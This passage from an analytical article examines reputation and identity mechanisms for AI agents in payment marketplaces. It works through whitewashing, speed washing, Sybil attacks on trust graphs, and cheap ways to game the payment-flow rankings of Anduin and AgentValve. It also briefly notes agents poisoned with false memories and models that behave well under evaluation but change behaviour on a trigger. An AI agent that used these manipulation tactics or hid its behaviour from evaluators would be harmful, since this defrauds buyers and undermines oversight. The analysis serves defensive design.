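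That check would miss two kinds of sale. An owner can privately hand over the wallet's key, which leaves no trace on the ledger. The owner can also use *ERC-8217*, an Ethereum proposal that ties an agent to a "master" token for something like a project or a fictional character. Whoever buys the master token controls the agent, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 doesn't change. That sale is public, but a reader has to know to look for it outside the ERC-8004 record.

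Attaching ratings to the model avoids the problem of sales but combines the records of sellers that use the same model. Most agent products rely on three model families, so a careful firm and a careless one would often share a rating.

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a running copy with its own user, history, tools and memory. They note that two instances of the same agent can behave differently enough to deserve different treatment. According to Flanagan, engineers at the recent internet standards meeting had not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. The distinction matters for ratings. If a thousand identical copies share one record and do ten jobs each, buyers have 10,000 observations of one configuration, more than any human translator could accumulate and enough to estimate a 90% success rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.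 But the copies will behave less alike as their memories fill, and a flaw they share will show up in all their work at once. If the owner registers each copy separately instead, buyers see a thousand newcomers, and the owner can quietly retire the ones with bad ratings.

None of the five candidates handles every case, so a buyer would do better to keep one record for the configuration, which mostly determines skill, and another for the principal, who mostly determines honesty. If the translator's owner leaks a manual, that should count against every agent the owner runs, whatever model it uses. A mistake by the model, such as confusing "boiler" with "kettle", should count only until the owner replaces the model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's identity should combine its operator, contact point, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks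 and past record.

An upgrade needn't erase an agent's whole record, because Xia and Wang's formula for using evidence from a related skill would also work for a related version. Suppose the old version did 90 of 100 jobs well, the new one has done 3 of 5 well, and old evidence counts for a tenth. The estimate for the new version is (3 + 9) / (5 + 10), or 0.8. The danger is also the same, since an owner could build a record with an excellent version and then use it to win trust for a bad one.

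### Why free names make newcomers suffer

An owner with a bad record may drop its identity and register a new one rather than disguise anything. This is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed the harm it does to everyone else in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

In their model, a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners, and everyone can look up the full history of every name. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. Some players leave after each period, and newcomers replace them. If a tenth leave each time, the average stay is ten periods.

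If nobody can change names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved well in the last period, and defect against anyone who didn't. Cheating raises a player's payoff by 1. The player has a 90% chance of still being there in the next period, when the punishment lowers its payoff by 2, so it expects to lose 1.8. With free name changes, the cheat returns as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with it again.

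Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them in a fraction *d* of periods. A cheat that returns under a new name has a 90% chance of meeting an established player, which costs it 2 in a period when dues apply. It has a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer, which costs it 1 because it can no longer collect dues itself. The average cost is 1.9, so cheating doesn't pay if

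0.9 × *d* × 1.9 ≥ 1

Established players therefore have to exploit newcomers in at least 58% of periods. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does much better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Under any convention, established players must be better off than newcomers, or players would gain by cheating and returning as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established players take from newcomers, because then at least one side gains. Distrusting newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in nearly every period, and newcomers would almost always be under suspicion.

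This is a second cause of the cold-start problem. Even if buyers could bear the risk of dealing with strangers, a society that treated newcomers as well as everyone else would encourage its cheats to return as newcomers. The 5% loss rises to 11% if a fifth of the players are new in each period. A young registry probably has a much larger share of newcomers than that, although the model assumes a population of constant size.

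Friedman and Resnick also point out that it is more wasteful for a newcomer to prove itself through low-stakes deals than through dues that benefit the other side. A new translator might therefore do better to offer established buyers a steep discount than to accept only tiny orders. However, their model leaves out what a buyer learns from a trial, which could justify starting with small orders.

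An entry fee for each name would replace the dues and let others trust newcomers from the start, but the fee is hard to set. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones. To deter a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, the fee has to be about 111, but a poor player gains only about 10 from its entire stay, so the fee would keep poor players out.

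Their preferred solution is for an issuer to give each person only one identifier per "arena", such as a single auction site. The issuer checks who is applying but need not learn which identifier the applicant uses. Players cooperate with anyone who holds such an identifier and hasn't misbehaved, and distrust everyone else. A cheat can't get a second identifier, so a newcomer who holds one deserves the benefit of the doubt. Newcomers don't have to pay dues, and nobody is too poor to join.

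For AI agents, the issuer would have to count principals, because counting agents wouldn't work when one command can make a thousand copies. The Danish firm would get one identifier for all its agents. An owner could try to get another identifier by setting up another company, so the issuer would need to check who owns each company. If the identifier's arena is only translation, a swindler can start afresh in bookkeeping, but an identifier that covers everything lets observers connect activities that a person may want to keep separate.

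### The argument that reputation cannot work for language-model agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, go much further. They argue that reputation is the wrong tool for language-model agents altogether. The argument has five steps:

1. Reputation both informs and punishes. It tells buyers what to expect, and it costs a cheat future business, which gives everyone a reason to behave.
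2. It does this only under eight conditions. The rated party keeps one identity, its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, and it deals with others repeatedly. Both it and the community remember what happened, and others can observe what it does. It feels the loss of reputation as a cost, new identities are expensive, and onlookers learn from seeing others punished.
3. Human beings meet these conditions because they have bodies, which persist, suffer and can't be duplicated.
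4. Language-model agents have nothing comparable. Owners can swap their parts, a prompt can change their character, their memory sits in a separate store that anyone with access can edit, and copies cost almost nothing.
5. The conditions therefore fail, and a score describes a name instead of whatever determines the agent's behaviour.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents and does harm, because people entrust more to an agent with a high score. They would replace it with limits set in advance, constant monitoring and automatic shutdown.

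The word "dissociative" comes from dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several personality states with gaps in memory between them. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving such a person a single credit score. They note that courts have never settled which personality should be held responsible for which acts, and they consider agents a harder case because agents lack the single body that a person's personalities share.

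Their evidence for the fourth step includes an experiment in which assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, attackers planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate just by sending ordinary queries. They also offer a thought experiment about a "virtual jail". If an agent's context records that it has been punished, it may write contrite sentences and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when somebody resets the context.

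The third step is weaker. Studies showing that exclusion activates the brain's pain regions explain how reputation affects people, but they don't show that reputation needs pain to work. Companies have no bodies, yet their reputations influence what they do. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation works through the shareholders who lose money and the executives who may face prosecution. That is a good answer, but it applies equally to an agent whose owner loses money.

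### Three replies and how well they hold up

One reply is that a bad record can punish the principal. Ratings can work even if they don't affect the translator, as long as the firm that collects the $45 cares about them. Hu and colleagues accept this for agents with an identifiable operator, which they call Level 1. At Level 2, work passes through a chain of agents, and the human at the end takes the blame for things they neither understood nor controlled. At Level 3 there is no principal, as when an agent launches other agents or keeps running after its owner has abandoned it. Hu and colleagues expect the "agentic web" to move towards Levels 2 and 3.

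An agent may have no principal, but a gate can refuse such agents, just as a bank can refuse an anonymous customer. At Level 2, the purchasing agent can hold the translator it hired responsible for the whole job and leave the translator to settle with its subcontractor. Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that humans own and AI systems run. Hu and colleagues object that this makes the owner liable without making the agent itself accountable, but that matters little to a buyer who can recover its money from the owner.

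Another reply is that reputation can work through selection, even if agents feel no remorse, just as shoppers avoid a brand of battery that leaks. If buyers drop bad configurations and keep good ones, the average quality of the agents they use will rise even if no agent learns anything. Hu and colleagues say that reputation as a statistical forecast is "degraded" by silent updates, drifting personas and editable memory. They add that some models behave well under evaluation but change their behaviour when they meet a trigger, so the observed behaviour isn't a fair sample.

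Triggers do limit what any record can show, but a record can still forecast behavior better than guessing, which is all a buyer needs for a $2 job. Experiments also count against the claim that agents can't respond to reputation. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested helped more often once others could report on them, with no change to the models' weights. Hu and colleagues say that RepuNet succeeded because its designers supplied fixed identities, stable configurations and no attackers. If reputation works for language-model agents under those conditions, the obstacle is the open network around them, and engineers may be able to change parts of that network.

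The last reply is that owners can prove which configuration they are running, and Hu and colleagues largely agree. They propose "configuration binding", which uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change to these would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm that the configuration is unchanged without revealing trade secrets.

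They leave open the hardest question, which is how fine-grained the binding should be. An agent's memory changes with every job. If each change resets the record, the translator will always be treated as a newcomer. If the binding leaves memory out, an attacker can plant a false memory without invalidating the proof. A workable compromise might bind the model, prompt and tools, and keep memory short or separate for each client. For owners who rent their model from a large provider, the provider may also update it without notice. And a proof that the software is unchanged doesn't show that it works well.

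The argument holds against scores attached only to a name or wallet, as in ERC-8004 today, but not against a record that includes the software version and can be traced to an owner with something to lose.

### When it pays to cash in a good name

An owner with something to lose may still cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats a good reputation as capital that brings in future business, which the owner would forfeit by cheating. But a good reputation also brings in larger orders, so there is more to steal.

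Suppose the $45 translator earns its owner an honest profit of $10 a period, and the owner values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today. The whole stream of profits is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, or $100. If the owner could never return after cheating, it would forfeit all of that. If it can start again under a new name but needs five periods without income, counting the present one, to rebuild its reputation, it forfeits only 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + 6.56, or about $41. If rebuilding takes one period, it forfeits $10.

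An owner who profits from this once will probably do it again. If each fraud brings in $50 and each recovery takes five periods, a career of repeated fraud is worth about $122, compared with $100 for honest work. Agents could shorten the recovery further, because software can complete hundreds of small jobs in an afternoon. Hu and colleagues call this "speed washing". A gate that counts jobs is easy to pass this way, but harder if it also requires months of history.

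Growth doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. If the translator's business doubles, cheating forfeits $82 instead of $41, but its clients also entrust it with twice as much. If it could steal $30 before, it would have lost $11 overall by cheating and would now lose $22. If it could steal $60 before, it would have gained $19 and would now gain $38.

Gatta and colleagues derive a general condition for the case in which reputations change very slowly. Let *f* be the honest fee as a share of the value that clients entrust to the agent, *θ* the share a cheat could take, and *β* the discount factor. Temptation rises with reputation if

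*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*)

The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee forever. In the main numerical example, the fee is 6% and a cheat could take 70%. A better reputation makes cheating more tempting when *β* is 0.9, because the future fees are worth only 60%, but less tempting when *β* is 0.95, because they are worth 120%. Cheating becomes more tempting when its advantage grows or its disadvantage shrinks, so it can become more tempting while still being unprofitable.

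An agent that cheats may not need a new identity. Gatta and colleagues show that an established agent has more reason to cheat if it can keep its old identity with a damaged record than if it has to start from nothing. A plain average lets a swindler keep nearly all its reputation. An agent with 500 ratings of 95 that then receives a 0 still averages 94.8. A gate should therefore treat a proven theft differently from a poor translation.

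Owners who plan to leave the market have no future income to protect, but Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which such sellers stay honest to the end because they can sell their names. That is an argument for ERC-8004's transferable accounts. But the buyer may be dishonest. An honest newcomer would pay up to $41 for the translator's account, the income it would otherwise miss while building a record. A swindler who could never earn such a record, but expects to steal $60 with it, can outbid the newcomer.

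### What a deposit changes, and what it costs

A deposit that the owner forfeits by cheating adds to the loss. With a $40 deposit, the translator's owner would lose about $81 instead of $41, or $50 instead of $10 if it can rebuild its reputation in one period. A deposit helps most where reputation is the weakest deterrent, because the owner loses the full deposit however quickly it can rebuild.

However, if the owner could earn 2% a period on the $40 elsewhere, locking it up costs $0.80 a period and cuts the profit from $10 to $9.20. Honest work is then worth less, so the total loss from cheating falls from about $81 to about $78. In this example, the deposit's deterrent effect is still much larger than its cost.

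Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business if the cost of locking up money exceeds 1 − *β* (10% a period in this example). That should be rare, because an owner who could earn that much elsewhere would also discount future income more heavily. Even then, under their assumptions, a larger deposit never makes cheating the better choice for an agent that was better off being honest.

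More worryingly, Gatta and colleagues also find that among agents that stay honest, a larger deposit never raises effort and can lower it. The required deposit grows with the volume of business, so extra customers become less profitable and the owner has less reason to earn good reviews. A deposit could stop the translator from running off with the money but also make its translations slightly worse. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. They haven't tested the model on market data, so nobody knows how large the effect on quality is.

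Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to deposits because a fee needs no judge. ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026, locks the client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work. This reduces what a cheat can take, instead of increasing what it loses as a deposit does. Deposits and locked payments are both only as reliable as the judge, and neither undoes the harm from a leaked manual.

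### Tying an agent to somebody who answers for it

Several projects now try to connect agents to accountable parties. They differ mainly in what a cheat has to do to get a clean start:

| Tie | What it connects the agent to | How a cheat starts again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Whoever controls the domain | Registers another domain | Domains are cheap and can change hands |
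| Verified legal identity | A person or company | Sets up a company or borrows an identity | Suing abroad may cost more than the loss |
| One identifier per principal | A person or company, possibly unnamed | Borrows an identity | An issuer has to check everyone |
| Deposit | A sum of money | Pays again | Favours rich owners and needs a judge |
| Proof of configuration | A particular version of the software | Changes the software | Doesn't show who profits |

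Domain names have attracted the most visible activity in 2026. Agent Name Service puts a version number in an agent's name, as in "v1.0.0.payments.example.com", so buyers could keep a separate record for each version. This works only if the owner changes the number whenever the software changes.

A rival design called DNSid also ties a lasting identity to an existing domain, backed by cryptographic proof. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined the advisory council of the group behind DNSid in July. The group belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain registries and so has a commercial interest in the approach. A domain that a firm has used for twenty years gives it a strong reason to behave well, because losing the domain would mean losing its website and email addresses as well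 as the agent's name. A newly registered domain provides little more assurance of good behaviour than a new wallet.

Verified legal identity makes whitewashing harder. Chan and colleagues divide it into two steps: checking who somebody is, and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Banks already check identity, but many online services know their users only by pseudonyms, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents dealing with each other. The link can also be broken, because anyone can strip identifying data from a message and some watermarks can be removed. The record may need to name more than one party, including the employee who runs the agent, the company that employs them and an insurer that has agreed to cover losses.

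Stronger ties also expose more about the people behind the agents. In Flanagan's example, a person's agent looks for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service can link the agent to its user, the services could combine their information to learn about both the condition and the interview. Flanagan adds that a service can often check that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it.

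The purchasing agent can require different ties for different jobs. For a web-shop text, a domain name and a few good ratings are probably enough. For the unpublished manual, it should insist on a company that the Danish firm could realistically sue, and on ratings for the version of the translator that will do the work.

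## Fake identities and how far a trust graph limits them

The purchasing agent could check a translation by ordering it from two sellers and comparing the results. It would learn little if one owner ran both sellers, because that owner could deliver the same bad text twice. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this kind of deception, in which one party runs several identities and passes them off as independent. Unlike a whitewasher, who drops one name before taking the next, a Sybil attacker uses many at once, often having them rate, pay or endorse each other.

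Douceur asked whether strangers on a network could prove they were distinct without a central authority to check them. The only direct proof is to do something a single party couldn't, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, perhaps an agent on an old laptop. An attacker with a thousand times the laptop's computing power can then pass as a thousand agents. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect identities without limit. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

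Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a network admits anyone with five members to vouch for them, an attacker with five identities in the network can use them to admit any number of others. Some systems that appear to have no authority still depend on one indirectly. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that derived identities from internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses.

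An open trust graph therefore can't count on keeping Sybil identities out, but it may be able to limit what they gain. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) conjectures that no decentralised reputation system can be generalisable, free of trusted parties and Sybil-resistant at once, so it tries to limit the benefit of an attack instead of preventing the attack.

### Why a score that treats everyone alike fails

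A score is symmetric if it depends only on the shape of the graph and not on which agent is which. EigenTrust is symmetric when it divides its starting trust equally among all agents. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as one that rates every agent equally.

An agent can game a symmetric score by copying the whole network. Suppose a mediocre translator registers one fake for every agent and copies every edge between them, so that the fakes form an exact replica of the society. A symmetric score depends only on the structure of the graph, so it must give the copy of the best agent the same score as the best agent. The translator now owns an identity that ties for first place, without having done any work.

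An attacker can also gain trust in EigenTrust just by adding many fake identities. Suppose that in the earlier network of A, B, C and D, the starting trust is divided equally among all identities and *a* is 0.2. If D adds a thousand fakes that trust only D, and D trusts only them, D and its fakes end up with more than 99.9% of all trust.

A Sybil-proof score therefore has to favour somebody, such as the observer or a set of pre-trusted agents. Personalised scores do this, but that alone doesn't make them Sybil-proof.

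### How two agents can trap a personalised score

Put all the starting trust on A again, so that new identities get none of it. D now stops trusting A and creates one fake agent, S. D gives all its trust to S, and S gives all its trust to D. A's personalised scores change as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.380 | 0.228 | 0.167 | 0.225 | – |
| After the attack | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.329 | 0.263 |

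D now has the highest score, and its fake, S, comes second. The walker gets stuck between D and S until it jumps home, as it did earlier when D gave all its trust to C. That trick depended on C trusting D, but with a fake, D doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

Adding more fakes doesn't raise the attacker's total. If D divides its trust among a thousand identities that all return it, each scores about 0.00026, D keeps its 0.329, and the total stays at 0.592. The attacker gains by keeping the walker inside a closed loop. B and C pass D a combined 0.148 in trust, and a closed loop can multiply this by at most (1 − *a*)/*a*, which is four when *a* is 0.2. Raising *a* to 0.5 would reduce the multiplier to one, but A would then learn less about distant agents.

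Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe the same weakness. An attacker needs only one Sybil identity and two very heavy edges, one in each direction. They also point out a drawback of the feature that makes extra fakes useless. In a random walk, agents that depend on the same introduction have to share the trust that comes through it, so if B introduces ten honest translators instead of one, each gets a tenth as much.

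### Cuts and maximum flow

Maximum flow avoids the loop by treating each edge as a pipe with a fixed capacity. An agent's score is the most that can flow to it from the observer through all the pipes together. Suppose the observer, A, has edges of capacity 9 to B and 3 to C. B has edges of capacity 4 to C and 4 to D, and C has an edge of capacity 4 to D. A can send D 4 units through B, 3 through C, and 1 through B and then C, so D's score is 8. B's score is 9 and C's is 7.

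D can't score more than 8 because everything that reaches it must use the edges from B and C, which can carry 4 each. These two edges form a cut, a set of edges such that every path from one part of a graph to another must use at least one of them. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow between two points always equals the capacity of the smallest cut between them. If D is an attacker, the two edges are also attack edges, which run from honest agents to one that the attacker controls. D can create a million fakes and connect them with edges of any capacity, but neither D nor any of its fakes will score above 8.

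Maximum flow also partly answers Douceur's objection that five accepted identities could vouch for others without limit, because an agent can pass on only as much trust as it receives.

Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which asymmetric scores based on paths and flows are Sybil-proof. "Sybil-proof" can mean that an attacker can't use fakes to raise its own score, or that it can't use them to overtake anyone. Stannat and colleagues state that maximum flow has both properties. Maximum flow does prevent attackers from raising their own scores, but the example contradicts the claim about overtaking. If C withdraws its trust in D, D's score falls from 8 to 4, below C's 7. C could do this less openly by replacing its edge to D with one from a fake that nobody trusts.

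Stannat and colleagues identify a more serious gap, which is that the limit of 8 applies to each identity separately. A thousand fakes behind the same two attack edges can therefore each score 8. If A lets each seller take an order worth its score in dollars, A could lose $8,000. The attacker can increase its gain by adding fakes, without doing more honest work than it did to earn the two edges.

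Closing this gap requires one limit that all the identities share. SumUp, a voting system from 2009, does this by sending flow from the person who collects the votes to all the voters at once. The $30 translator had two hundred glowing ratings from wallets the purchasing agent didn't know. If all of those wallets sit behind two attack edges that can each carry one vote, at most two of the ratings count.

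### Whether attackers really have few friends

A trust graph can limit fake identities only if few edges, called attack edges, connect them to honest users. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), both designed for social networks, assume that attackers can create accounts freely but can't persuade many honest people to befriend them. In both systems, each user sends random routes through the friendship graph and accepts another user only if their routes meet. Two honest users' routes usually meet because the honest part of the graph is well connected, while a fake's routes seldom reach that part because there are so few attack edges. The number of fakes accepted grows with the number of attack edges, and in tests with a million users SybilLimit accepted about 200 times fewer per attack edge than SybilGuard.

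Real social networks don't fit the assumption well. In 2011, researchers at the University of British Columbia ran about a hundred fake accounts on Facebook for eight weeks, and real users accepted more than a third of their friend requests. Researchers who examined banned fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, found that most had links to real users and few or none to other fakes, so no narrow cut separates such accounts from real users. Agents could be even less selective than people if their owners program them to accept every request.

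The honest part of an agent network may also be poorly connected. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) built a graph from Ethereum payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents from January to August 2026. Its 1,055 owners fell into 137 disconnected groups, the largest with 213 owners. Random routes from honest owners in different groups would never meet, so a system like SybilGuard would reject most of these owners along with the fakes.

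### Anduin and the price of a false connection

A payment is harder to get from a stranger than an accepted friend request. Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues published in November 2026, uses the payment history that x402 already leaves on public blockchains. They first show how cheaply an attacker can fool three simpler rankings:

- *Number of customers.* The attacker's wallets pay its own service, so it loses only the transaction fees, which average $0.017.
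- *Number of shared customers.* This ranking counts only customers that have also paid one of the buyer's existing providers. It is a form of collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought". Each fake customer needs one more tiny payment, this time to an honest provider.
- *Spending by shared customers.* One fake customer pays a trifle to an honest provider and a fortune to the attacker's service. First place costs about $0.02.

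Anduin instead measures the flow from buyer to candidate along the payment routes described earlier. Suppose the purchasing agent has paid a freight agent $4 and is considering a new translator. One customer has paid $8 to the freight agent and $8 to the translator. Another has paid $1 to each. The three versions of Anduin give the translator different scores:

- The *flow score* is the ordinary maximum flow. All routes start with the purchasing agent's own $4, so the score is 4.
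- The *sum score* lets each customer use the full $4 separately. The larger customer contributes 4 and the smaller one contributes 1, for a total of 5.
- The *amplified score* multiplies the $4 by the number of customers the two providers share, which gives a pool of $8 that either customer can draw on. The larger customer can carry all of it, so the score is 8.

The two looser versions exist because the flow score ranks candidates poorly. It left several candidates tied for 78% of buyers, and the new provider that the buyer paid next came first for at most 5.4%. The 23.6% reported earlier came from the amplified score, compared with 23.2% for collaborative filtering. The amplified score therefore gave extra protection without being less accurate than collaborative filtering.

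By the main theorem, if an attacker pays a total of *m* dollars to providers it doesn't control, none of the three scores for its service can exceed *m*, however many fake customers it creates. Every route to the attacker's service has to go from one of the buyer's known providers to a fake customer, so the proof cuts the graph at those steps. The capacity of each step is what the fake customer actually paid the provider, and these payments total at most *m*. The flow score also can't exceed the amount the buyer itself has spent.

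Ramji and colleagues then calculated what it would cost to put a fake service in first place, using 90 days of payments from their set of 66 million. They tested 813 buyers who went on to pay a new provider:

| Buyers attacked | Their total spending | Collaborative filtering | Flow score | Sum score | Amplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest buyer | $12,612 | $1.86 | $289 | $289 | $291 |
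| 79 largest | $37,566 | $53 | $4,096 | $3,183 | $5,490 |
| All 813 | $41,331 | $358 | $4,673 | $4,330 | $8,259 |

An attacker would have to spend 20% of the buyers' own total spending to capture all 813 of them under the amplified score. This is 23 times the cost under collaborative filtering and would deter many frauds. But reaching only the largest buyer costs $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending over the 90 days, and the attack is profitable if the fake service can divert more than that.

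The protection is also weaker for buyers that read further down the list. Getting into the top 25 for all 813 buyers costs an attacker $554 under the amplified score, compared with $50 under collaborative filtering. A purchasing agent that compares 25 offers and picks the one with the most attractive description could lose most of the protection.

The test covers an unusually active group. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90 days, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following month, and the 813 in the test are among them. A buyer with no payment history gets no ranking from Anduin.

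### Where Anduin's guarantee stops

The cost figures count all money paid to honest providers as a loss to the attacker, but the attacker may be able to use or resell what it buys, such as data or computing time. An attacker that needs those services anyway would pay little extra for its fake connections.

The theorem also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a payment would reflect genuine service rather than manipulation. That may be true of the payment, but an attacker can serve a few customers well and then start manipulating, just as an established agent can start to cheat.

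With the amplified score, a few honest customers make manipulation much cheaper. Suppose the translator in the example belongs to an attacker and the larger customer is honest. With this customer alone, the translator's score is 4. The attacker then creates one fake customer that pays one cent each to the freight agent and the translator. The two providers now share two customers instead of one, so the pool doubles to $8, and the honest customer's payments are large enough to carry all of it. The translator's score rises from 4 to 8, and the attacker has spent less than five cents, including fees.

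This trick stops working once the score reaches roughly what the honest customers have paid, but a translator with many satisfied customers could gain a lot before then. It is much less effective against the sum score, where the same fake would add only one cent. At its best, the sum score ranked the right provider first for 21.9% of buyers, so a buyer would lose little accuracy by using it.

The sum score fails if the attacker runs one of the buyer's known providers, which the theorem also rules out. Suppose the purchasing agent once paid $4 to a useful dictionary service whose owner also runs a fraudulent translator. The owner creates a thousand fake customers, and each pays $4 to the dictionary and $4 to the translator. The owner gets all the money back except about $34 in fees. The translator's sum and amplified scores are now both 4,000. Only the flow score stays at 4, because the purchasing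 agent's own $4 payment still limits it.

Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a customer paid a provider instead of the dollars. This gave the best accuracy of all, ranking the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. It would also slow an attacker down, because a fake customer needs thirty days to build up thirty days of payments. But a thousand fakes can do this over the same thirty days, so the method doesn't limit their number.

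### AgentValve and trust that runs out

Anduin ranks providers but doesn't limit how much a buyer then spends. AgentValve, which Zhang, Luo and Kate released in October 2026, allows or blocks each payment. It builds on the flow check of Bazaar, the older marketplace system. Bazaar also reserves the flow while a deal is open and permanently removes it if the buyer reports fraud. AgentValve replaces Bazaar's central operator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

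Capacities in AgentValve are amounts of money. Suppose the capacities in the example of A, B, C and D are in dollars, and A wants to buy a $5 translation from D:

1. A's software searches for routes to D and finds one for $4 through B and one for $1 through C.
2. The contract checks that every edge on these routes has enough free capacity. If so, it pays D the $5 and reserves the capacity, in a single step that no other payment can interrupt.
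3. A rates the work. A good rating releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct edge of $5 from A to D. A neutral rating, or none by the deadline, only releases the capacity. A bad rating destroys it.

The cut around D can carry $8, and A's payment has reserved $5 of it. Until A rates the work, the honest agents together can send only another $3 to D and its fakes. Their total exposure to D is therefore at most $8 at any moment, however many identities it runs. The thousand fakes that could each score 8 under maximum flow now share this limit.

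Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities on the Ethereum graph and on artificial graphs. The amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the cut, whereas it grew 10,000-fold under a rule based on the number of good ratings. This follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the code works as intended.

Newcomers enter through "TrustRoots", honest agents that the system's founders choose in advance. A new seller pays a fee that it can't recover, and a TrustRoot extends it capacity equal to the fee. A cheat that pays $10 to enter and steals $10 therefore breaks even, and can't do better by splitting the fee among a hundred fakes. The fee is expensive for honest sellers too, because a translator has to pay $10 before it can accept its first $10 order. Relying on TrustRoots also brings back EigenTrust's problem of who chooses the pre-trusted agents.

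The limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, but not total losses over time. If D does the $5 translation well, A's good rating raises the cut around D from $8 to $13, so D can steal more later. A buyer may also fail to notice a fraud before the deadline. If D leaks the manual and A finds out months later, the reserved capacity will already have returned, and D can do the same to another client. A longer deadline would let buyers catch more frauds, but it would also lock up honest agents' capacity for longer.

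### Attacks from the buyer's side

Because bad ratings destroy capacity, a malicious buyer can use them to harm honest agents. It sends a payment along a chain of these agents and then complains about the work, which wipes out trust they had built up among themselves. In a society of translators, a competitor could use this to cut its rivals off from their customers.

AgentValve makes the attacker pay for this. The route has to start with an edge from the attacker to an honest agent, which the attacker can get only by paying that agent and giving it a good rating. The system also limits the number of steps in a route. With a limit of six steps, for example, the attacker can pay an honest agent $10 to get a $10 edge, then send another $10 along that edge and through four edges between honest agents to a seller it secretly owns. When it complains, it destroys $10 on each of those four edges,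 or $40 in total. The second $10 went to its own account, so the attack cost $10.

In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of honest capacity for every dollar it pays to honest agents, where *H* is the maximum number of steps. A closer calculation lowers this bound to *H* − 2 when *H* is at least 3, which matches the $40 in the example. They note that the attack can cost less, because an honest seller might later refund the attacker while the edge created by the purchase remains. As with Anduin, the attacker also receives whatever it paid for.

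The effect of losing forty dollars of capacity depends on where the edges are. In the Ethereum graph, removing the most central edge disconnected 11.8% of the pairs of owners that had been able to reach each other. Removing the 50 most central edges out of 1,628 disconnected 50.7%, compared with 6.1% for 50 random ones. On an artificial graph of 2,048 agents with six edges each, removing even the most central 5% of edges disconnected under 2% of pairs. The danger therefore seems to come mostly from how sparsely connected the present network is.

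A buyer can also block others without destroying anything. It reserves a route, gives no rating, waits for the deadline to release the capacity, and reserves it again. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open. Shorter routes reduce the amount that one payment can tie up but make it harder for honest strangers to reach each other.

Payments often fail even when a path connects the two owners. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments between connected owners on the Ethereum graph, each worth no more than about $12. With at most six steps and four routes per payment, only 41 went through. Another 44 would have failed under any limits on steps and routes, because the total flow was too small. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents, 85% of payments succeeded with the same limits, and all succeeded with more generous ones. The Ethereum graph is an optimistic estimate of trust, because it counts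 every past payment as evidence of a satisfied customer.

Each payment costs between about $0.04 and $0.21 in blockchain fees if buyer and seller already have a direct edge, and more if the route is longer. That fee would be trivial for the purchasing agent's $45 translation, but it is several times the $0.01 that a typical x402 purchase costs. Buyers making such small purchases would need a cheaper blockchain or a way to approve many purchases at once.

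### Resisting fakes and judging quality

A score that can't be manipulated can still be useless. Ramji and colleagues give the example of a constant rating, which nobody can manipulate because it is the same for everyone. Maximum flow is more useful, but it measures how strongly honest agents are connected to a seller, so it can't correct their judgement. If B and C can't read Korean and are happy with D's bad translations, their edges to D are as strong as if the work were good. No Sybil defence will weaken those edges, because none of the three agents is a fake identity.

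A low flow score means that the seller has received little trust through the observer's connections, which is almost no evidence of how well the seller works. An excellent translator with one small customer has the same narrow cut around it as a swindler with one gullible customer.

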